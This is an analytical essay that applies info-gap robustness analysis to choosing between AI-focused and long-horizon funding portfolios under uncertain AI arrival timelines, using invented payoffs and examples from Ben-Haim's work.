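Uncertainty about the rate of arrival can give a forecast a fatter tail, which makes very late arrival more likely. *Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2025) starts from a waiting time with a constant rate and then makes the rate uncertain. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, the waiting time follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail. The table uses a version in which the chance of still waiting after *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/6.7). This version has the same *p* as the original forecast, 0.6, but it gives a 6% chance that AI won't arrive within a century, while the constant-chance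 forecast gives about 0.01%.

Moving about a fifth of the probability is enough to produce this tail, but no finite limit on relative entropy allows it. The average wait is infinite, and the constant-chance forecast makes long waits so improbable that the relative entropy is infinite too. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes entropy sets in general for leaving out too many relevant distributions, and recommends the Wasserstein distance instead. The Wasserstein distance wouldn't help here, because the average distance the probability has to move is also infinite.

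The two-peaked case represents the view that current methods will either succeed soon or stall. It puts 0.6 on arrival within five years, 0.4 on arrival after 25 years, and nothing in between. The forecaster has misplaced more than half the probability, well beyond the portfolio's robustness of 0.30, but the AI-heavy portfolio is still worth 6.0. So an error larger than the robustness can be harmless.

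A forecast with a constant yearly chance of transformative AI gives no probability to its never arriving, so the entropy family excludes "never" however large *h* becomes. Many analyses that use total variation exclude it too, because, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes, most of the literature considers only alternatives that put no probability where the nominal distribution has none. A forecaster can fix this by giving "never" some probability at the start, but the amount matters a lot under an entropy limit. Raising "never" to 50% uses 0.51 nats if the forecast gives it 10%, and 1.61 nats if the forecast gives it 1%. Under total variation the two corrections are almost the same size, 0.40 and 0.49. The worked example avoids the problem because its late window, with a probability of 0.4, already includes no arrival.

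### How Ben-Haim handles an uncertain distribution

Ben-Haim puts uncertain probability distributions inside info-gap models in several ways, most of which depend on which part of the distribution the evidence supports. His *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Uncertainties* (2020) considers a load whose distribution engineers know well near the centre and badly in the tails. In the tails, the true probability density can differ from the estimate by up to a fraction *h*. In the centre, the curve keeps its shape and is rescaled only to keep the total probability at 1. If the estimated probability of a failure in the tails is 1% and the engineer can accept 3%, the robustness is 2, because the tails could be three times as heavy as estimated.

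A funder might likewise trust a timeline forecast for the first 30 years and doubt it after that. The constant-chance forecast puts a 6.4% probability on arrival after 30 years. An *h* of 1 could double that to 12.8%, which would lower *p* only to 0.56. For *p* to fall to 0.30, arrival after 30 years would have to be more than eight times as likely as forecast, so the robustness is about 7.3. This high robustness depends on trusting the relative chances of every date in the first 30 years, which are what most people disagree about.

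This method makes a thin tail heavier but not fatter, since multiplying the tail by a constant doesn't change how fast it shrinks. In his 2025 lecture, Ben-Haim therefore also uses an envelope that shrinks only with the square of the distance from the average. An envelope is a curve that sets how much error to allow at each point. In a normal distribution, the probability of a result more than two standard deviations below the average is about 2.3%. With a tail shaped like the envelope, it would be 10.8%. He uses such comparisons to judge whether a robustness of 3 is large. He offers no formula for choosing the envelope, but lists engineering judgment and reasoning by analogy among the ways to do it.

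His closest parallel to an AI timeline concerns mice. In *Statistical Tests with Distributional Uncertainty* (2009), he considers a test for chronic wasting disease, which affects deer. Researchers inject mice with material from a deer's antlers and wait. If no mouse has shown signs of the disease after some time, either the deer was healthy or the disease is taking unusually long to appear, and nobody knows the distribution of the delay well. For times *t* after some point *s*, he lets the real density *f*(*t*) exceed the estimate *g*(*t*) by a limited amount:

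*f*(*t*) ≤ *g*(*t*) + *hs*/*t*²

The extra term integrates to exactly *h* over all times after *s*. So if *s* is ten years and the wait is for transformative AI, *h* is the most probability the forecast can have wrongly left out of the late window. The AI-heavy portfolio's robustness is again 0.30. Unlike an interval around *p*, this model also limits how late the missing probability can fall, because at most a tenth of *h* can come after year 100.

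The limit applies only to probability moving to later dates. Any amount can move to earlier dates, even when *h* is zero. This makes sense for a disease test that fails only when symptoms come late, but it would be a bad way to compare portfolios, because early arrival reduces the value of long-horizon work and the sets would put no limit on that risk.

Ferson and Tucker (2008) suggest a two-sided alternative that builds info-gap models from nested probability boxes, which are upper and lower bounds on a cumulative distribution. For a timeline, the bounds could keep the chance of arrival by any given year within *h* of the forecast's chance for that year. This extends the interval around *p* from year ten to every year and allows fat tails and two peaks. The fat-tailed distribution in the table is within the bounds when *h* is 0.12.

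### Errors in the payoffs

A funder with a perfect timeline forecast could still choose badly, because the payoff estimates may be wrong. If *p* is exactly 0.6, the AI-heavy portfolio misses its target of 4.5 once the early payoff of AI work falls by about a third, from 10 to below about 6.7. An error that large is plausible because the leverage multipliers behind that payoff come from a survey that asked a slightly different question.

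Errors in the date and errors in the payoffs reduce the same margin. An analyst can study them together by giving each uncertain quantity its own scale, as Ben-Haim does for the coefficients of an economic model. Suppose each unit of *h* allows *p* to fall by 0.1 and the early payoff of AI work to fall by 1. The robustness would be 3 if only *p* were uncertain and 3.3 if only the payoff were. When both are uncertain, it is about 1.85, because a *p* of 0.415 combined with a payoff of 8.15 is enough to miss the target. The analyst has to judge how an error in one quantity compares with an error in the other, since no timeline forecast contains that information.

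It also matters whether the probabilities or the values of the outcomes are uncertain. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, applies info-gap theory to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to choose between two lotteries and then between two others. The second pair came from making the same change to both lotteries in the first, so anyone who maximises expected utility should make the matching choice each time, but many people don't. Ben-Haim shows that a robust satisficer who is unsure of the probabilities, and less sure of them in the more complicated lottery, can switch as people do, while one who is unsure only of what the prizes are worth never switches.

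Part of that contrast comes from how he set up the two calculations. For uncertain probabilities, he works out the worst result of each lottery separately. For uncertain prizes, he takes the difference between the lotteries and applies the same error to both, so the one with the higher estimate always wins. An analyst comparing portfolios must also decide whether an error can harm one portfolio without affecting the other.

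The worked example holds its payoffs fixed, so its robustness figures cover only errors in the date. But the payoffs also depend on the date in ways that two windows can't capture. In the example, AI work yields 10 whether transformative AI arrives next year or in nine years, although the earlier date would give a funder eight fewer years to spend the money and see results. Correcting this would take more windows, each with its own payoffs to estimate.

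## AI-heavy and diversified portfolios compared

If the nominal forecast of 0.6 is too high by *h*, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 6 − 5*h* and the diversified portfolio is worth 5.2 − 2*h*. Their robustness at a performance target *r* is therefore:

- AI-heavy: ĥ = (6 − *r*)/5
- Diversified: ĥ = (5.2 − *r*)/2

With the same invented payoffs, the results at four targets are:

| Performance target | AI-heavy | Diversified |
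|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.40 | Unlimited |
| 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5.5 | 0.10 | 0 |

The diversified portfolio has unlimited robustness at a required value of 4.0 because it is worth 4 even when early arrival is impossible. It has no robustness at 5.5 because it is worth only 5.2 when the forecast is exactly right.

The diversified portfolio tolerates slightly more forecast error than the AI-heavy one if the funder's target is 4.5, but only half as much if the target is 5.0. The two robustness curves cross where (6 − *r*)/5 = (5.2 − *r*)/2, at a target of about 4.67 and a horizon of about 0.27. Ben-Haim calls this switch in which portfolio is preferred a preference reversal.

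In this example, the diversified portfolio is more robust than the AI-heavy one only for modest targets. A demanding target is close to the most that the diversified portfolio would deliver if the forecast were right, so even a small forecast error can make it miss. The AI-heavy portfolio loses value faster as the error grows, but it is more robust for demanding targets because it would deliver more if the forecast were right.

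Ben-Haim proves, for a broad class of linear models, that two robustness curves cross if and only if the option that looks better on the best estimate is also more sensitive to error. The AI-heavy portfolio meets both conditions. It leads by 0.8 at the nominal forecast, but its worst-case value falls by 3 more per unit of *h* than the diversified portfolio's, so the lead disappears at *h* = 0.8/3, or about 0.27. This is also the AI-heavy portfolio's ranking robustness, the largest error at which it still beats the diversified portfolio in every case. The theorem assumes that errors can grow without limit, whereas *p* can fall by only 0.6. If the nominal lead were more than 1.8, the AI-heavy portfolio would stay ahead even at *p* = 0, and the curves would never cross.

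### How much the difference in robustness is worth

At a target of 4.5, the diversified portfolio's robustness of 0.35 is only a small advantage over the AI-heavy portfolio's 0.30. The diversified portfolio reaches the target if *p* is at least 0.25, and the AI-heavy one if *p* is at least 0.30, so the choice affects whether the funder meets the target only if the right probability lies between those two values. In that range the diversified portfolio is worth 0.10 to 0.25 more, but if the forecast is right, it is worth 0.8 less. A funder would have to care a great deal about the exact figure of 4.5 to choose the diversified portfolio for this advantage.

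The case for diversifying is stronger at a target of 4.0. The AI-heavy portfolio misses this target whenever *p* is below 0.20 and can fall as low as 3, while the diversified portfolio always meets it.

The same curves also show how much each portfolio guarantees for a given forecast error. If the forecast may be too high by 0.20, the AI-heavy portfolio guarantees 5.0 and the diversified one 4.8. For an error of 0.35, the guarantees are 4.25 and 4.5. This may be an easier way to choose for a funder who has some idea of how wrong forecasts can be but finds it hard to name a target.

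Ben-Haim calls choosing by the worst case at a fixed error the min-max strategy, and he uses a pair of crossing curves to show that it and robust satisficing can lead to different choices. Suppose a funder is sure that 0.6 is too high by no more than 0.4. The worst cases are then 4.0 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 4.4 for the diversified one, so min-max favors the diversified portfolio. If the same funder needs 5.0, robust satisficing favors the AI-heavy portfolio, because it meets that target for errors up to 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the diversified one. But if the error does reach 0.4, both portfolios miss the target, and the AI-heavy one misses by more.

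### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim's standard example of an innovation dilemma, in his slides *The Innovation Dilemma* (2017), is the choice between a familiar technology and a promising but less certain one. *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim 2019) adds that new attitudes and social conceptions can create the same problem. The choice between the two portfolios is an innovation dilemma because the AI-heavy one looks better but depends more on a doubtful forecast.

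The fullest worked case concerns a moth. Ben-Haim, Osteen and Moffitt (2013), in *Policy Dilemma of Innovation*, start from the discovery of the light brown apple moth, an Australian pest, in California in 2007. Officials launched an eradication programme. Several entomologists at the University of California replied that the moth had probably lived there for decades, could not be eradicated and was doing no damage to crops. The paper reduces the decision to two options, with figures typical of the real dispute:

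| | Programme cost | Estimated loss | One unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Intervene | $0.09 billion | $0.55 billion | $0.55 billion |

Intervention has the larger error because it might fail, and because spraying might harm people's health or provoke trade sanctions. Robustness here is how many units of error an option can absorb before the total loss exceeds what the official will accept. The two options' robustness curves cross at a loss of about $1.4 billion. Intervening is more robust if the official must keep losses below that figure, and doing nothing is more robust if the official can tolerate more.

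Ben-Haim and colleagues then ask whether intervention is robust enough to rely on. At the crossing point, its robustness is only about 1.3 units. If an official judges that the estimates could be off by "a few" units, such as three or five, the advantage of intervention at low losses isn't credible. By the paper's formula, an error of three units would mean a loss of $1.7 billion without the programme and about $2.3 billion with it, so the official should do nothing.

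The same reasoning would apply to a funder who suspects that a forecast of 0.6 could easily be 0.3 too high. The AI-heavy portfolio has the advantage only for errors below 0.27, so such a funder shouldn't count on that advantage. This is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which errors are plausible. Ben-Haim and colleagues say that the official can make that judgment without putting a probability on it. It is still a rough opinion about likelihood, and it determines the choice in the moth case.

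With two periods instead of one, the official has four policies, since the programme can run in both periods, either one or neither. On the best estimates, policies that intervene more rank higher. For acceptable losses above about $2.3 billion, the ranking by robustness is the reverse. All four robustness curves cross at one point because each period of intervention lowers the estimated loss by the same amount per unit of uncertainty it adds. The curves in the worked example also cross at one point, with shares of the budget in place of periods.

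In the paper, whether the curves cross also depends on how the official weights the experts by credibility. When the optimists, who say that the moth is harmless, get a weight of 0.2, the curves still cross. When they get 0.7, doing nothing is more robust at every level of loss. The programme then has only a 15% chance of saving $0.55 billion, which is worth $0.083 billion, less than its cost of $0.09 billion. The official no longer faces a dilemma because intervention no longer looks better on the best estimate.

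Robustness curves may cross so close to one end of the range that the crossing hardly matters. In *Innovation dilemma suggests that 'better' models are not always better*, Zyga (2017) reports Ben-Haim's comparison of an innovative model with a state-of-the-art one. The measure is the probability that an argument based on the model is sound, and the state-of-the-art model is more robust at every required probability up to 0.9965. The two portfolios' curves cross at a target of 4.67, well inside the range a funder might reasonably set, so the target affects the choice of portfolio.

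### A portfolio that timeline errors cannot hurt

AI work gains 8 when arrival is early instead of late, and long-horizon work loses 4. A funder can therefore set the gain on one against the loss on the other. If *a* is the share of the budget in AI work, the two cancel when

8*a* = 4(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 1/3, the mix that was an exception to zeroing. Its AI work yields 3.33 if arrival is early and 0.67 if it is late, and its long-horizon work yields 1.33 and 4, so the total is 4.67 either way.

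The mix is immune to errors in the arrival date, but at the nominal forecast it is worth 1.33 less than the AI-heavy portfolio. When early arrival is certain, it is still worth only 4.67, while the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 8. The mix is also not immune to errors in the payoffs. If the early payoff of AI work were 8 instead of 10, the mix would be worth 4.27 at the nominal forecast, its value would again depend on *p*, and the immune share would rise from one third to 40%. A funder who adopts the one-third mix is therefore relying on the payoff estimates instead of the timeline forecast, and people may know even less about the payoffs.

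For any share *a*, the value of the portfolio is

4.67 + (12*a* − 4)(*p* − 1/3)

The curves cross where *p* is one third because a unit of AI work and a unit of long-horizon work are then worth the same. The second term of the formula is zero, and every mix yields 4.67. No mix can therefore guarantee more than 4.67 across all values of *p*, and only the one-third mix guarantees that much.

Any mix with more than a third of the budget in AI work reaches 4.67 only if *p* is at least one third. Its robustness at that target is therefore exactly 0.27, so the curves for all these mixes pass through the same point. Mixes with less than a third in AI work do worse as *p* rises and are already worth less than 4.67 at the nominal forecast.

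For a target above 4.67, the portfolio needs *p* to exceed one third by (*r* − 4.67)/(12*a* − 4). This amount shrinks as *a* grows, so putting everything into AI work is the most robust choice. At a target of 5.0, that choice has a robustness of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the AI-heavy portfolio. At 5.5 the figures are 0.16 and 0.10. Below 4.67 the order reverses. At a target of 4.0, putting everything into AI work has a robustness of 0.35, the lowest of all the mixes that favour AI work.

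Robust satisficing therefore doesn't lead to a compromise when every mix is available. A funder with a target above 4.67 should put everything into AI work, as a funder who maximised expected value would. A funder with a lower target can have unlimited robustness by holding about one third in AI work. The share can be anywhere from 31% to 37.5% at a target of 4.5, and from 25% to 50% at 4.0. The diversified portfolio, with 50% in AI work, has unlimited robustness only at targets of 4.0 or less.

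The crossing point depends on how much transformative AI undercuts long-horizon work. If AI didn't undercut it at all, the immune portfolio would contain only long-horizon work, and the curves of the AI-heavy and diversified portfolios would cross at a target of 6.0 and a horizon of only 0.10. The AI-heavy portfolio would then keep its advantage only if forecast errors were small.

### Ben-Haim's portfolio model

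Going all in is an odd recommendation from a method for dealing with ignorance. Ben-Haim's own model of a portfolio shows where it comes from. An investor divides money between assets whose returns are uncertain. The best estimate of each return is its historical average. The sets of possible returns are ellipsoids centred on these averages, and their shape comes from the historical covariances, which measure how much each return varies and how far the returns move together. The size of the ellipsoid is the unknown *h*. The worst return within *h* of the estimate is then

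nominal return − *h* × exposure

and the robustness of the portfolio is

ĥ = (nominal return − target) / exposure

Exposure is √(*q*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*q*), where *q* lists the amounts invested and *W*⁻¹ is the historical covariance matrix. This is the standard deviation the portfolio's return would have if the future resembled the past. A robustness of 2 means that the return could be two of these standard deviations below its estimate and still meet the target. If the target is the return on a safe asset, robustness has the same formula as the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance. Ben-Haim (2022) presents the model as an extension of mean-variance analysis, the standard theory that weighs a portfolio's average return against its variance. He does not assume that future returns will follow the historical distribution.

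The worked example has the same form. Its exposure is how much the portfolio's value changes per unit of error in *p*. For any mix with at least a third in AI work, this is 12*a* − 4, which gives 0 for the one-third mix, 2 for the diversified portfolio, 5 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 8 for AI work alone. These figures come from the assumed payoffs because there is no record of past arrivals of transformative AI from which to estimate covariances.

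The formula also shows that the target doesn't affect the choice of portfolio when every asset has the same nominal return. The numerator is then the same for all portfolios, so the investor should choose the one with the least exposure. For the funder, this would happen if the nominal forecast were one third. AI work and long-horizon work would then look equally good, and the one-third mix would be the most robust choice for every target below 4.67. When the nominal returns differ, the investor has to trade a higher return against a higher exposure, and the target determines how much extra exposure a higher return justifies.

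Small differences between portfolios are enough to create a dilemma. In another of Ben-Haim's examples, two portfolios each hold 70 units of a safe asset for every 30 of a risky one. The first has estimated gains of 4% on the safe asset and 8% on the risky one. The second has estimated gains of 3.6% and 7.6%, but its errors are smaller by a quarter to a third. The investor wants a 99% chance that the reserve left over will stay above some floor. The first portfolio is more robust when the floor is high, and the second is more robust when it is low enough.

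In most financial models, uncertainty leads investors to hold several assets, even though the expected return per dollar doesn't fall as they put more into one. *A framework of distributionally robust possibilistic optimization* (2022) has an example with six assets. Without uncertainty, the best portfolio holds only the fifth, which has the highest average return. With uncertainty, one of the best portfolios has 61% in the sixth asset, only 3% in the fifth, and the rest in two others. The sixth has a slightly lower return than the fifth and the smallest variance of the six. Spreading money works here because the returns vary partly independently, so when one asset does badly, the others may not.

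The funder in the worked example can't get this benefit, because both payoffs depend on the same number, *p*. Suppose instead that *p* is known to be 0.6 and the payoffs are in doubt. AI work is then worth an estimated 6.8 and long-horizon work 3.6. Let one unit of error be 2 for AI work and 1 for long-horizon work, and let the errors be unrelated. By Ben-Haim's formula, the most robust portfolio has 43% in AI work at a target of 2 and 61% at a target of 3. At a target of 3.6 or above it has 100%, because long-horizon work would not exceed the target even if its estimate were right, and adding it would reduce the portfolio's margin over the target proportionally more than its exposure to error. So unrelated errors justify some diversification, but only for a funder with a low target.

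### Diminishing returns

The example has so far assumed constant returns. A simple way to relax this is to replace each budget share with its square root. Half the budget then does about 71% as much good as the whole budget would in the same kind of work. The square root is only a convenient illustration, since nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in either kind of work. The portfolios become

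- AI-heavy: 0.866(2 + 8*p*) + 0.5(6 − 4*p*) = 4.73 + 4.93*p*
- Diversified: 0.707(2 + 8*p*) + 0.707(6 − 4*p*) = 5.66 + 2.83*p*

At *p* = 0.6 the AI-heavy portfolio scores 7.69 and the diversified one 7.35. Taking square roots raises all the scores, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but the break-even probabilities can, and the break-even probability rises from one third to 0.44. The curves now cross at a target of 6.90 and a horizon of 0.16, so the diversified portfolio draws level if the forecast is 16 percentage points too high, instead of 27. Raising each share to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5 makes the diminishing returns milder and puts the break-even probability at 0.37.

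An immune mix still exists. The two kinds of work offset each other when the square root of the AI share is half that of the long-horizon share, so AI work gets a quarter as much money as long-horizon work. This mix, 20% AI work and 80% long-horizon work, yields 6.26 whatever *p* is. That is 19% less than the AI-heavy portfolio's value at the nominal forecast, compared with 22% less under constant returns.

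The biggest change is that the curves no longer all cross at the same point, and the most robust choice no longer jumps to 100%. The table shows the robustness of the two portfolios and the best available mix at each target.

| Performance target | AI-heavy | Diversified | Most robust mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.34 | 0.48 | Unlimited, for example with 20% in AI work |
| 6.5 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30, with 45% in AI work |
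| 7.0 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15, with 64% in AI work |
| 7.5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04, with 75% in AI work |

As the target rises from 6.26 to 7.69, the AI share of the most robust mix rises steadily from 20% to about 78%, which is also the share with the highest expected value at the nominal forecast. The AI-heavy portfolio is therefore nearly the best choice for someone who trusts the forecast, whereas it was an arbitrary stopping point when returns were constant.

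Diminishing returns also make the choice of portfolio matter less. At a target of 7.0, the AI-heavy portfolio, the diversified portfolio and the most robust mix can all tolerate errors of 0.13 to 0.15. With constant returns and a target of 5.0, the AI-heavy portfolio tolerated twice as much error as the diversified one. A funder who believes returns diminish about this fast, and who needs about 7.0, could put anything from half to three quarters of the budget into AI work with little effect on how much forecast error the allocation can tolerate.

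## How wrong the forecast can be before the ranking changes

A portfolio can miss its target and still be the better choice. If the right probability of early arrival is 0.36, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 4.80 and the diversified one 4.72. Neither satisfies a funder who needs 5.0, but the AI-heavy portfolio is still ahead. The opposite can happen too. If the right probability is 0.25, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 4.25, which is enough for a funder who needs 4.0, but the diversified one would have been worth 4.50. (The payoffs are still the invented ones.)

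A funder who wants the better portfolio, and not just an adequate one, needs to know how wrong the forecast can be before the order changes. Ben-Haim's name for this property is decision stability. Suppose option 1 looks better than option 2 on the best estimate. Its ranking robustness is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which it still beats option 2, by at least some margin Δ, in every case the set allows:

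ĥ(Δ) = max { *h* : [ min ( *R*(*q*₁, *u*) − *R*(*q*₂, *u*) ) over all *u* in *U*(*h*) ] ≥ Δ }

This is the ordinary robustness function with option 1's lead in place of its result and the margin Δ in place of the target. If Δ is zero, option 1 only has to do at least as well as option 2. The comparison uses the same *u* for both options, since only one future will happen. Separate robustness figures use each option's own worst case instead.

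### Three versions of an army

Ben-Haim (2018), in *WEI-WUV for Assessing Force Effectiveness*, applies the idea to a scoring method that has a long history in the US Army but that critics have widely dismissed. The method multiplies the number of each weapon by an expert's score for that weapon and by a weight for its category, such as tanks or helicopters, and adds the results. The scores are matters of judgment. The AH-64 attack helicopter, for example, counts for 1.77 times as much as the older AH-1S, but another expert might choose a different number.

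He compares a standard force with an innovative one, which has only the newer tanks and helicopters and better anti-tank missiles, and a conservative one, which has only the older equipment. Using scores the US Congressional Budget Office published in 1988, the innovative force gets about 140,000 points, the standard one 122,000 and the conservative one 103,000. As a percentage of the average of the two scores compared, the innovative force leads the standard one by 14% and the conservative one by 31%, and the standard force leads the conservative one by 17%.

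These leads are fragile. The method adds up weapons as if they neither helped nor hindered each other, so Ben-Haim lets an unknown interaction raise or lower each force's total by up to a fraction *h* of the pair's average. In the worst case, the leader loses points and its rival gains the same number, so the lead disappears once *h* reaches half the percentage gap. The three rankings are guaranteed only while *h* stays below 6.9%, 8.6% and 15% respectively.

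At the nominal forecast, the AI-heavy portfolio leads by 0.8, or 14% of the two portfolios' average value of 5.6, about the same as the smallest lead among the armies. If the two values could be wrong independently, a 7% error in each would be enough to reverse the order, even with a perfect timeline forecast.

Ben-Haim also tests errors in the scores themselves. One lead is more than twice as large as another, but all three rankings hold until the scores and weights are wrong by about 22%. The largest lead comes from changing the most weapons, so it is exposed to more of the errors. The funder's larger leads are also no more stable than smaller ones under constant returns. Putting the whole budget into AI work gives a lead of 1.6 over the diversified portfolio, twice the AI-heavy portfolio's lead, but both leads disappear when *p* falls to one third, where all mixes are worth the same.

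Ben-Haim's last test concerns experts who disagree about the scores. He measures *h* in multiples of their disagreement and asks how much they can disagree before the ranking becomes unreliable. When they differ by 25% of each score, the ranking robustness is about 0.9, which he describes as nearly four times the uncertainty and reasonably substantial. This seems to be a mistake, because by his own definition of *h*, 0.9 means that the scores can be wrong by nine-tenths of the disagreement, which is 22% again. The ranking could therefore reverse within the existing range of expert opinion. In his lecture notes, where the numbers of weapons are also uncertain, he says instead that the nominal preferences seem substantial but are not robust.

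### Ranking robustness of the two portfolios

If the forecast can be wrong by *h*, the AI-heavy portfolio's smallest possible lead over the diversified one is 0.8 − 3*h*, so its ranking robustness is

ĥ(Δ) = (0.8 − Δ)/3

If no margin is required, *p* can fall by 0.27, from the nominal 0.6 to the break-even probability of one third, before the ranking changes. A higher *p* only increases the lead.

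If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median arrival date moves from 7.6 to 17.1 years away as *p* falls from 0.6 to one third. The forecast median can therefore be up to 9.5 years too early before the diversified portfolio becomes better. For a forecast made in October 2026, this is a shift from 2034 to 2043.

Ben-Haim compares a robust decision to one that people with very different knowledge would all reach. A foundation's trustees could use ranking robustness this way. Anyone who puts the probability of early arrival above one third, and accepts the payoffs, should prefer the AI-heavy portfolio to the diversified one. If two trustees both meet those conditions, they can vote for the same grants even if one expects transformative AI in three years and the other in fifteen.

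The trustees would have to agree on the payoffs, though, and the 9.5 years depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Break-even probability | Ranking robustness | Tolerable error in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.33 | 0.27 | 9.5 years |
| Square-root diminishing returns | 0.44 | 0.16 | 4.4 years |
| AI doesn't undercut long-horizon work | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.4 years |
| AI work yields 4, not 2, if arrival is late | 0.20 | 0.40 | 23.5 years |

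The last row has some support from Forethought, which observes in its note that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. If that benefit is large, AI work loses less from late arrival than the worked example assumes. But for a funder who doubts this benefit and also expects diminishing returns, revising the forecast by a few years may change the ranking.

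The margin Δ is useful when switching portfolios is expensive. Suppose switching costs 0.3 per unit of budget, because grantees have to close projects and hire new people. A funder who holds the diversified portfolio should switch only if the AI-heavy one is ahead by 0.3, which requires *p* to be at least 0.43. A funder who holds the AI-heavy portfolio should leave it only if it is behind by 0.3, which requires *p* to be below 0.23. If *p* is between those figures, both funders should keep their current portfolios, even if they share the same forecast and payoffs. Ben-Haim likewise notes that an army may have economic or political reasons not to go back to its standard force unless that force is much more effective.

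Ranking robustness can only support the option that ranks first at the nominal forecast. The diversified portfolio ranks lower there, so it has no ranking robustness. If 0.27 seems too small to rely on, Ben-Haim advises looking for more information, more analysis or more options. In an innovation dilemma, a funder may still prefer the option that looks worse at the nominal forecast, but has to justify that choice by comparing how much error each option can withstand on its own. The crossing robustness curves show this comparison.

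### Why crossing curves can give false comfort

In the two-window example, the ranking robustness and the horizon of uncertainty at which the two robustness curves cross both happen to be 0.27. In general, the ranking can reverse before the curves cross, but never after.

Let portfolio 1 be the one that leads on the best estimate. For a given *h*, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the lowest values that portfolios 1 and 2 can have in the set *U*(*h*). The curves cross at the *h* where *w*₁ and *w*₂ become equal.

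1. Take the case in the set that is worst for portfolio 1. There, portfolio 1 is worth exactly *w*₁.
2. Portfolio 2 is worth at least *w*₂ in that case, because *w*₂ is its lowest value anywhere in the set.
3. So in that case portfolio 1 leads by at most *w*₁ − *w*₂.
4. The smallest lead in the whole set can't be larger than the lead in this one case. It is therefore also at most *w*₁ − *w*₂.

As long as portfolio 1 stays ahead in every case, its worst-case value *w*₁ is at least as large as portfolio 2's, *w*₂. Portfolio 2's worst case therefore can't overtake portfolio 1's until portfolio 2 is ahead in at least one case, so the crossing horizon is an upper limit on ranking robustness.

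The two figures agree when the same case is worst for both portfolios and gives the smallest lead. In the two-window example, that case is the lowest *p* in the set. The figures can differ when the portfolios have different worst cases, because the worst-case values then come from two arrival distributions that can't both be right.

### A very early arrival

According to Ben-Haim, large robustness justifies a decision only if the sets include a realistic description of the world at some *h*. The two-window example does not meet this condition because it treats all arrivals within ten years alike. Suppose we split the early window into "very early" (within three years) and "middle" (three to ten years). In the very early window, AI work yields only 6 because the funder has little time to spend the money well, and long-horizon work yields nothing because none of it has matured. The other payoffs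 are the same as before.

| | Very early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| AI work | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Long-horizon work | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| AI-heavy portfolio | 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Diversified portfolio | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Lead of the AI-heavy portfolio | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |

At the nominal probabilities, the AI-heavy portfolio is worth 5.3 and the diversified one 4.6, a lead of 0.7. Let *h* be the amount of probability the forecaster may have put in the wrong window.

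The AI-heavy portfolio's lead shrinks most if the forecast puts probability in the middle window that belongs in the late window. The portfolio is ahead by 2 in the middle window and behind by 1 in the late window, so moving probability *h* this way reduces the lead from 0.7 to 0.7 − 3*h*. The ranking reverses when *h* exceeds about 0.23.

Each portfolio's robustness curve uses the forecast error that lowers that portfolio's value most. For the AI-heavy portfolio, this is again a move from the middle window to the late one, which leaves it worth 5.3 − 5*h*. For the diversified portfolio, it is a move from the middle window to the very early one, which leaves it worth 4.6 − 3*h*. The curves cross at *h* = 0.35, and a funder who took this as the ranking robustness would overstate it by half.

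When between 0.23 and 0.35 of the probability may be in the wrong place, the two ways of comparing portfolios disagree. At 0.30, the AI-heavy portfolio has the higher guarantee, 3.8 against 3.7 for the diversified one, but the two figures come from different cases. The AI-heavy portfolio yields 3.8 when the misplaced probability belongs in the late window, and the diversified portfolio would yield 4.0 in that case. The diversified portfolio yields 3.7 when the probability of arrival within three years is 0.5 instead of 0.2. Because the two cases cannot both be right, a funder who must choose one portfolio should give more weight to the ranking robustness. The curves remain useful for judging whether either portfolio would be good enough.

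The gap between the two figures can be much larger. Suppose *h* is the chance that the forecaster's model is worthless, in which case arrival could follow any distribution. The AI-heavy portfolio does worst if arrival is late, the diversified portfolio does worst if it is very early, and each yields 3 in its worst window. Their worst-case values are therefore 5.3 − 2.3*h* and 4.6 − 1.6*h*, which don't meet until *h* is 1. The AI-heavy portfolio is more robust at every target between 3 and 5.3, so the curves show no dilemma. But if a worthless forecast means late arrival, the AI-heavy portfolio's lead is 0.7(1 − *h*) − *h*, and the diversified portfolio ranks higher once *h* exceeds about 41%.

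In this example, splitting money between AI work and long-horizon work protects the funder if transformative AI comes late, but not if it comes very early. The diversified portfolio then gets its worst result, because half of the budget yields nothing. A funder who worries that AI could arrive earlier than forecast, as well as later, would need a different kind of hedge, such as insecticide-treated nets or other work that produces benefits quickly. Within AI work, Forethought suggests that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if timelines are short.

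### Do strong interventions depend on timelines at all?

Holly Elmore (2025), who leads PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people worried about AI risk already know enough to act. Her organization campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI models. Elmore accepts that a good timeline estimate can inform someone's work, but thinks most updates don't matter to anyone with a strong intervention. If every small change in the forecast matters to a project, she suspects the project is too fragile to be worth doing. In info-gap terms, she is claiming that strong interventions have high ranking robustness.

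The worked example supports her view for small updates. Moving the median from 7.6 to 8.6 years reduces the AI-heavy portfolio's lead from 0.80 to 0.66, and it would take nine or ten such delays to reverse the ranking. David Manheim, replying to her, says that the policies needed against mass unemployment or existential risk are the same whether the danger is five or seven years away. In the example, the AI-heavy portfolio leads in both cases, by 1.25 with a median of five years and by 0.89 with a median of seven. In another reply, the useful level of detail is roughly two years versus five versus twenty. The example fits this too, since the AI-heavy portfolio is better at two and five years and the diversified one is slightly better at twenty.

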